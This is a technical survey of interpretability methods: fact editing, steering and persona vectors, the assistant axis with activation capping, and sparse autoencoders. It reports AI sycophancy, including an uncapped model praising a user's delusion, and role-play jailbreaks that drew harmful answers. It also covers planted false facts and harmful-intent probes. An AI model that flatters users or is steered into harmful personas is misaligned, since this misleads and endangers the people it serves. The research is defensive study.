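Researchers still differ on how to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses causal tracing, while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients. Trying edits at several layers and measuring the results, as the study of diffusion models did, avoids the disputed assumption.

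Inferring a fact's location from a successful edit is no safer than the reverse. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible change to a model's activations at a given location and found that, in their example, changes at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. ROME's success shows that a middle layer can hold a new fact after an edit, but it is much weaker evidence that the layer held the old one.

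### Ripple effects

A new fact usually implies others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edited models draw these implications and leave everything else alone. One of their examples adds a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the family of the musician Prince:

| Test | Correct result after the edit |
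|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling |
| Composition with the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Composition with another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Nicholas |
| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
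| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit. Even so, methods that change weights averaged only 38% to 66%. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. Scores were lower for well-known subjects, probably because more facts depend on them. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

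The two-dimensional case helps explain such failures. An edit spreads to other keys according to their overlap with the edited key, regardless of what the facts mean. The key (0, 1) received none of the change, which is right for an unrelated fact but wrong for one that follows from the edit.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. A model can combine a fact in its prompt with other facts as it processes the text, whereas a weight edit changes the output for one key and affects other outputs only through keys that overlap with it.

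### Weight editing in 2025 and 2026

The high success rates reported in earlier studies depended on how researchers had tested the edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to try to correct models' wrong answers to questions. Six methods, including a corrected version of ROME, succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

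Many earlier tests gave the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked only whether it predicted the next token, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama-3-8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate in one comparison fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

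Repeated editing gave even worse results. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of the three models tested. Simple fine-tuning had the highest average success rate, 40.5%, but it badly damaged unrelated knowledge.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a geometric explanation for this damage, which they describe as a hypothesis that others can test. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. A change of 0.1 is trivial along a direction where activations typically measure 10, but it is ten times the normal signal where they typically measure 0.01. Repeated edits can add up along these weak directions. The evidence is mixed. Larger distortions were associated with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but the association was not significant for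 AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to confine edits to directions that existing knowledge does not use.

They also edited a reasoning model, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. After a sequence of edits, the model got 1% of the new facts right with ROME, 46% with AlphaEdit, and 90% with a method that stores new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones. On questions that required using a new fact, it scored 7.6% with AlphaEdit and 45.3% with retrieval. Sometimes an edit produced the right next token, but the model's written reasoning then returned to the old fact. Retrieval makes every answer slower, while a weight edit adds no time once it is done.

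Models do not always collapse after many edits, however. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied newer editors, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, that stay stable over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Before each change, these editors rescale the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, using a mean and standard deviation that they update throughout the sequence. Removing this step made performance collapse at once. Earlier edits made later ones work better by making the estimated mean and standard deviation more accurate.

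Ren and colleagues did not test these editors, so their results don't contradict Ma and colleagues'. But Ma and colleagues count an edit as good if the model recalls the new fact, still recalls it when the prompt is rephrased, and keeps unrelated facts unchanged. A model could meet all three conditions after 20,000 edits and still fail to work out that Prince is Nicholas's brother.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone has changed. This could help detect a false fact planted in a model. An operator who wants only a temporary change in behaviour can instead change activations during a run, without changing the weights.

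## Steering vectors: adding a direction to change behaviour

A steering vector is a fixed vector that an operator adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The most common way to build one is to contrast two sets of examples. A researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait, such as flattery, and on texts that don't, and records the activation h at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

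v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without the trait)

In later runs, the operator adds v at the chosen layer with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The average is (2, 1) on flattering texts and (0, 1) on the others, so the difference is v = (2, 0). Adding 1.5 times v to the activation (1, 3) gives (4, 3). If the rest of the model computes the logit of a flattering reply with the weights (1, −0.5), the logit rises from 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If there are only two possible replies, the probability of the flattering one rises from 0.38 to 0.92.

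In a real model, many non-linear layers follow the change, so researchers have to measure its effect by experiment. They often rescale v to length one, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does, so that α alone sets the size of the change. In the example, v would become (1, 0), and α would have to be 3 to produce the same change.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which uses vectors computed from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" to control a text's sentiment and topic. Inference-time intervention, from the same year, aimed to make answers more truthful. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues extended activation addition by averaging over large sets of contrasting prompts, and applied it to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Most studies of reliability examine this version, called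 contrastive activation addition. According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it is appealing because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the collection of contrasting examples, which is slow by hand. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a character trait to produce a "persona vector" for it. A language model turns the description into prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two groups of answers.

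The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an operator can add a steering vector with a negative strength to suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced. It also describes using the vector to monitor the trait without intervening on the model.

The resulting vector depends on how the behaviour is described. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "hallucination" as making up facts to seem more knowledgeable, which leaves out honest mistakes. Even a careful definition can cover several kinds of behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted text expressing an "evil" persona into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, cruelty for pleasure, and two rare kinds, attacks after a challenge and harm in the name of ideals. The persona vectors changed throughout pretraining, mostly early on. The differences corresponded to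 different versions of the persona, so a vector labelled "evil" represents one model's version of evil at one stage of training.

### The assistant axis

Companies train chat models to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates this character from the others a model can play. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

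The researchers began with 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer played the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activations over the answers that did. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers as its normal self, minus the average over the roles it fully played.

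Lu and colleagues found a direction similar to the assistant axis in a separate calculation, which used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors varied most. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. At the middle layer, its cosine with the assistant axis was above 0.71 in all three models.

To test what the axis does, the researchers added it with positive and negative strengths. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

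Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to misuse. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. These prompts got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, mostly without increasing refusals. For example, a steered Llama playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

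The axis can also track how a model shifts during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since its previous reply (0.10). So the model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written rather than on earlier turns.

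Distance from the assistant correlates only moderately with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, a model first answered a harmless question in a given role and then received a harmful request. Its position during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

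### Activation capping

Adding a vector pushes every activation, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when an activation falls below a threshold τ on the assistant axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (0.5, 3) is 1.5 below the threshold along v, so capping moves it to (2, 3). The activation (3, 3) is above the threshold, so capping leaves it unchanged.

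Capping only one layer had no useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the positions measured across normal and role-playing answers, which is roughly the normal assistant's average.

With these settings, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold based on results from the same kinds of test, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

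They also replayed several long conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, where a user withdrew from everyone else, the capped model stayed supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

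The experiments did not include frontier models, models trained to reason at length or real users. Anyone can compare the capped and ordinary versions of Llama on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited readers to attack the capped version, which they described as "not unbreakable".

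The axis may also work less well outside English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar assistant vector in many languages. The cosine similarity with the English vector averaged 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.713 for those with little. The vectors for languages with little training text were also about half as long, so the model separates the assistant less clearly from other characters in those languages. A threshold set on English answers might be wrong for them.

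### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

A steering vector made by subtracting averages includes every difference between the two sets of examples, even those that separate the sets poorly. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead trained a predictor to recognise a concept, then found the direction in the activations that most affected its predictions. *Science* published the work in February 2026.

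Their predictor, a recursive feature machine (RFM), works as follows at each layer:

1. Label each recorded activation 1 if its prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Fit a function f that predicts the label of an activation from the labelled examples, giving nearby examples more influence.
3. At every example xᵢ, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the direction in which the prediction rises fastest.
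4. Combine the gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
5. Use M to redefine distance as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), so that differences which matter to the prediction count for more, and repeat from step 2.
6. Take the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions were most sensitive, and point it towards the concept.

For example, if the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1), M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction the two gradients share.

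The researchers tested 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (of marriage or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), favourite places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one GPU.

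Steering could change the content of a model's output as well as its tone. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate a Python program and added a vector for JavaScript. Of 15 translations that a judge model had given top marks, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other needed a stray bracket removed first. They also asked the same model whether Newton was born in America. It normally answered that Isaac Newton was born in England, but with a vector for the American football player Cam Newton, it answered that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. A vector from principal component analysis made it claim that Isaac Newton was born in Massachusetts.

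Steering vectors can also change behaviour by degrees. A vector learned from product reviews rated one to five stars moved the average rating in reviews the model wrote smoothly between the extremes.

### Which token supplies the activations

A later study of the same 512 concepts, which shares an author with the *Science* paper, found that an apparently minor choice had a large effect. Llama's prompts end with four tokens that announce the model's reply, and a researcher has to decide which of them supplies the activations. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average steering score for two ways of extracting the vector:

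| Token that supplies the activations | RFM | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reply's header | 61.3% | 49.4% |
| The word "assistant" | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| Marker that closes the header | 49.3% | 42.1% |
| Line break | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 78.2% | 74.4% |

Beaglehole and colleagues had used the marker that closes the header. With RFMs, that token gave a score of 10.3% for fears and 99.0% for moods, while the marker that opens the header gave 74.5% for fears and 72.5% for moods. Someone who tried only the closing marker might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

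The method in the last row relies on a prefix that the researchers put at the start of half of their prompts. The prefix sets the concept, for example with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, the method picks the token that attends most to this prefix. With the token chosen this way, simply subtracting averages did better than an RFM with any fixed token.

A prefix about snakes should affect an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky, yet both prompts normally get the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced this 1 with the amount of attention from the token to the prefix, and the RFM score rose from 78.2% to 94.8%.

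The researchers asked five questions per concept, tried up to ten strengths for each question, and counted the best result. The scores therefore measure whether some strength can bring out the concept, so a score of 95% does not mean that an operator can pick one setting and get the concept 95% of the time.

The new results also complicate the *Science* paper's claim that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". With attention-based labels, the model with 8 billion weights scored 94.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.5% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 83.0%. Tripling the training data raised the larger models' scores to 84.3% and 85.9%, still below the small model's. With ordinary labels, one larger model did better than the small one and the other did worse. How easily a model can be steered seems to depend on the extraction method at least as much as on the model's size.

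### Strength and layer

The useful range of strengths is narrow and varies from model to model. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose ranges that began where the answer first changed and ended where it became incomplete or incoherent. For vectors of length one, they used strengths of 0.55 to 1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.40 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-70B and 15 to 21 for Qwen2.5-32B. The Llama ranges are for attention-based labels. A strength that works on one model may therefore have no effect on another or make its output incoherent.

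A single steering strength may not suit every input. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how words such as "some" suggest "not all". People draw this inference readily from "some", but they rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho took activations from four models for sentences with 121 word pairs of this kind and moved them towards the inferred meaning. When every pair was steered with the same strength, the inferred meaning became more common overall, but the original differences between pairs disappeared (correlations of −0.02 to 0.05 with the order before steering). When the strength varied by pair, some of the order survived (0.27 to 0.39), although the varied strengths may have supplied part of it. Cho measured only the similarity between activations and did not have the models generate text, so the effect on their answers is uncertain.

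Researchers have not found a single best layer either. Lu and colleagues added the assistant axis at one middle layer to change the model's role. In a test on 25 concepts, Davarmanesh and colleagues got the best results on Llama 3.1 8B by steering all the layers they considered. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, but steering half of them worked nearly as well when the researchers picked the layers where attention to the prefix was most often significant.

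### When steering backfires

An average improvement can hide many cases in which steering has the opposite effect. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure this example by example. It found that some concepts could not be steered and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happens. Each test question had one answer that showed the target behaviour and one that did not, and the score was the first answer's logit minus the second's. The vectors raised the average score for every type of training prompt, but they lowered the score in 29% to 43% of individual cases. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, they lowered it in about half of cases.

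Part of the problem is that a vector can pick up the format of the examples. The 2024 study found that how well steering worked often depended on which token stood for the desired answer and where that answer appeared in the list. Simple changes to the training data did not fix this. Vectors also carried over less well to new prompts when the model did not normally show the desired behaviour, which is when an operator is most likely to want steering.

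Braun looked for predictors of steering failure using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat, now an old model. Each pair of training examples gives its own difference between activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 2) and (2, −2). Their average, (2, 0), is 45 degrees away from both. If the model represents the behaviour differently in the two contexts, the average fits neither context well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering vector. A researcher can check both predictors before steering.

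Reversing the sign of a vector does not always reverse its effect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models in strategic games and found that positive and negative steering had consistently unequal effects, so altruism and its opposite may not lie on a single line. The steered models' statements also diverged from the strategies they played. An evaluation based only on a model's statements could therefore misjudge whether steering has changed its choices.

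A steering vector may also change properties that nobody intended to change. Braun calls directions entangled when changing one property along them also changes another. In word embeddings, for example, the direction for gender overlaps with directions for occupations, so shifting "programmer" from man to woman gives a vector near "homemaker".

### Changing behaviour without explaining it

Successful steering, like a successful weight edit, does not show how a model normally produces a behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, adding (3, 0) to the activation (1, 3) raised the logit to 2.5. Adding (0, −6) instead gives (1, −3), whose logit is also 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The second vector is at right angles to the first, and the coordinate it changes had the same average with and without flattery. Because both vectors have the same effect on the output, that effect can't show which one, if either,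 matches what the model does when it flatters someone unprompted.

In real models, too, different vectors can have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic and a judge to reduce sycophancy. The best of them worked 68% as well as a vector built specifically for sycophancy on a Gemma model, and 98% as well on a Qwen model, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector. As the paper notes, this does not prove that the mechanisms differ, since later layers might turn both changes into the same one. Braun also found that seven types of training prompt gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, with similar effects.

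Classification can also find the wrong direction to add. Suppose a model represents every Chinese sentence as its English translation shifted by (3, 1), and that within each language the first coordinate varies widely between sentences while the second hardly varies. A classifier that tells the languages apart will rely almost entirely on the second coordinate, so its direction will be close to (0, 1). But translating a sentence from English to Chinese requires adding (3, 1). Beaglehole and colleagues point out this possibility and consider it an open question why directions found by classification steer so well in practice.

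An interpretation is more credible when several kinds of test support it. The assistant axis tracks which role a model is playing, and adding it changes that role. Lu and colleagues also added it to base models, which had not been trained as assistants. When asked to complete "My job is to", these models more often described therapists and consultants and less often gave a religious purpose. That suggests the axis builds on helpful human characters that the model learned from ordinary text. These tests don't show which parts of the network compute a model's position on the axis, or how later layers turn that position into a harmless answer.

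## Sparse autoencoders: features that can be read and turned up or down

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on a model's unlabelled activations. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. After training, researchers work out what each feature responds to. They don't have to choose a concept and collect examples of it beforehand, as they do to build a steering vector.

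Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. If a model uses only a few of its many concepts on any one token, a few directions from a long enough list should describe each activation well.

### Training an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the active features' directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version at Anthropic:

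f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the model's activation, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, d_i is the feature's direction and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training also sets the encoder weights w_i and the constants b_i and b_dec. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be completely inactive. Training minimises

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖]

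The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "fog" with (0, 1) and "San Francisco" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation is x = (3, 4), and b_dec is zero. The encoder weights for "San Francisco" are (0.6, 0.8) and its constant is −0.5, so the feature's activation is 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5. The encoder weights are (1, −1) for "bridge" and (−2, 1) for "fog", and both constants are zero. Their sums are −1 and −2, so both features stay at zero. The rebuilt activation is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7,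 3.6), which leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4).

The squared length of this error is 0.25. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 and the loss is 1.15. Using 3 of "bridge" and 4 of "fog" would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty, and so the loss, would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore favours the description with one feature, even though it is slightly wrong. A perfect reconstruction from "San Francisco" alone would need an activation of 5, not 4.5. The penalty systematically pushes activations below their correct values, a fault called shrinkage.

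Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature activations for each input (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

### Labelling features

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two examples: a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes.

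Autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so language models write most of the labels. A model compares texts where a feature's activation is high with texts where it is low, then names the concept that distinguishes them. Researchers score the label by having a language model mark which new texts contain the concept and comparing its answers with the feature's actual activations.

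Testing a feature on well-chosen inputs can make its label more precise. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. But similar bugs in two other programming languages and a division by zero did, so they labelled it as a feature for errors in code.

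### Clamping a feature

These inputs show what activates a feature, but not what the feature does. To find out, researchers clamp it, which means holding its activation at a chosen value c while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues rebuilt the activation with the clamped value and then added back the reconstruction error, so that everything the autoencoder had failed to capture stayed in place. The result is

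x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

If the highest activation recorded for "bridge" in the example is 2, clamping the feature to ten times its maximum means setting c = 20, which changes the activation (3, 4) to (23, 4). An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token, whereas clamping adds whatever amount brings the feature to c. Setting c to zero ablates the feature.

When the researchers clamped the code-error feature to three times its maximum, Claude responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. This is good evidence for the label, because the effects were opposite and both fit it.

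### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

By early 2024, several groups had found readable features in small language models, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial one. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

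The researchers found the best-known feature by giving the model only the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listing the features most active on the last word. The first, number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder, responded to the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

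The same feature was active on a photograph of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Some features are active on almost any image, so the researchers first discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained. It was also the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek.

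Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then rated how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The label fitted the strong activations very well. Weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

The researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum at every token. When asked about its physical form, Claude would normally answer that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself", according to Anthropic's announcement.

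Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours that May as "Golden Gate Claude". If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not retrained the model or added hidden instructions to the prompt.

The demonstration showed that the feature's direction can cause the behaviour its label suggests. The researchers had chosen the label only by looking at what activated the feature, so this result was not guaranteed. The demonstration also gave the public a vivid example of how researchers could find something specific inside a large model and change it.

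Setting the feature to ten times its maximum shows much less about how Claude normally uses it, because values that high never occur in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features are normally active together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely. Anthropic concluded that its features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world, but raising a feature far above its normal range is not enough to establish this.

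Removing features that are active at their ordinary strength is a better test of how the model normally uses them. Templeton and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the logit for "Sacramento" fell relative to the logit for "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

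Most of these would have been hard to find from activations alone. The California feature ranked 97th by activation on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

### Missing and divided concepts

The three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. The remaining variance isn't necessarily noise. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder.

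Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. An autoencoder usually had a feature for a concept only if the concept's frequency in the training text was at least about one divided by the number of working features. On this estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. The largest one had only about 12 million, because 65% of its 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers thought that finding every feature with their methods would take far more computing power than training Claude had. (A concept without its own feature may still be present as a combination of broader ones.)

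Larger autoencoders also divide concepts more finely. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest one corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. If these finer features are meaningful, the autoencoder's size sets the level of detail, and no single list of features is the correct one.

Sometimes the features are not meaningful. In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a text about Lisbon activates "capital city" and "Lisbon", each with strength 1, along two perpendicular unit directions. The penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2·λ, or about 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce a "Lisbon" feature that includes the meaning of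 "capital city", and a "capital city" feature that does not activate for Lisbon. An engineer who used the "capital city" feature to detect capitals would miss Lisbon without any warning.

Kim and colleagues describe a related fault, in which two features split mathematical vocabulary between them for no discernible reason. Each feature looks fine on its own, so the fault is visible only when someone compares the two.

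### Labels that fit loosely

Labels usually come from a feature's strongest activations, which are few and atypical. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that weak activations fit the label less well, but argued that strong ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of clamping, but a weaker defence of treating any activation of a feature as a sign that its concept is present.

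They also had no good way to measure the opposite error, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, because they rated only texts on which the feature was active.

Automatic labels are also hard to evaluate because language models both write and grade them, and nobody knows the correct label for a feature. A low score could mean that the feature responds to several unrelated things, or that it responds to something clear, such as a word ending, that the labelling model missed. Kim and colleagues separate these cases by comparing labels from three generators, scoring them in three ways and having people check selected features.

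An average score can also hide bad features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an autoencoder in which a few unreadable features do all the reconstruction while a huge number of others each detect one particular pair of words. Its average score would still be excellent. The researchers recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

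In 2025, the same team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting users' harmful intent. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained.

The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training set. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to do well on this test because they thought a probe limited to a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe that can use the whole activation.

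Instead, the ordinary linear probe did better on the new prompts. It scored over 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. No single feature could separate even the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it scored distinctly lower on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

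Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the further training on chat data. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the rest of the gap arose because the features were poorly learned or because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few basic concepts.

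Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no consistent advantage for autoencoder probes on 113 classification tasks, even when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a lower reconstruction error may not reliably predict how well an autoencoder does on such tasks. After these results and others on steering, the Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The team still considered autoencoders useful for some purposes but no longer expected them to transform the field.

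### Finding concepts nobody had thought of

Peng and colleagues accept these results but think the tests measured the wrong thing. In every failed test, the researchers had named the concept beforehand, and there are many good ways to detect or promote a concept already named. An autoencoder can produce a list of candidates when nobody knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues cite work that used one to find concepts, such as "surprise", that predict how many readers click on a headline. Researchers are familiar with surprise but may not have known in advance that it would predict clicks.

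Templeton and colleagues make the same point with Othello-GPT. The first linear probes failed because researchers had guessed wrongly how the network represented the discs. A method that learns features without labels would not have needed that guess.

In the Google DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the autoencoder had improved the data for the linear probe that later outperformed it.

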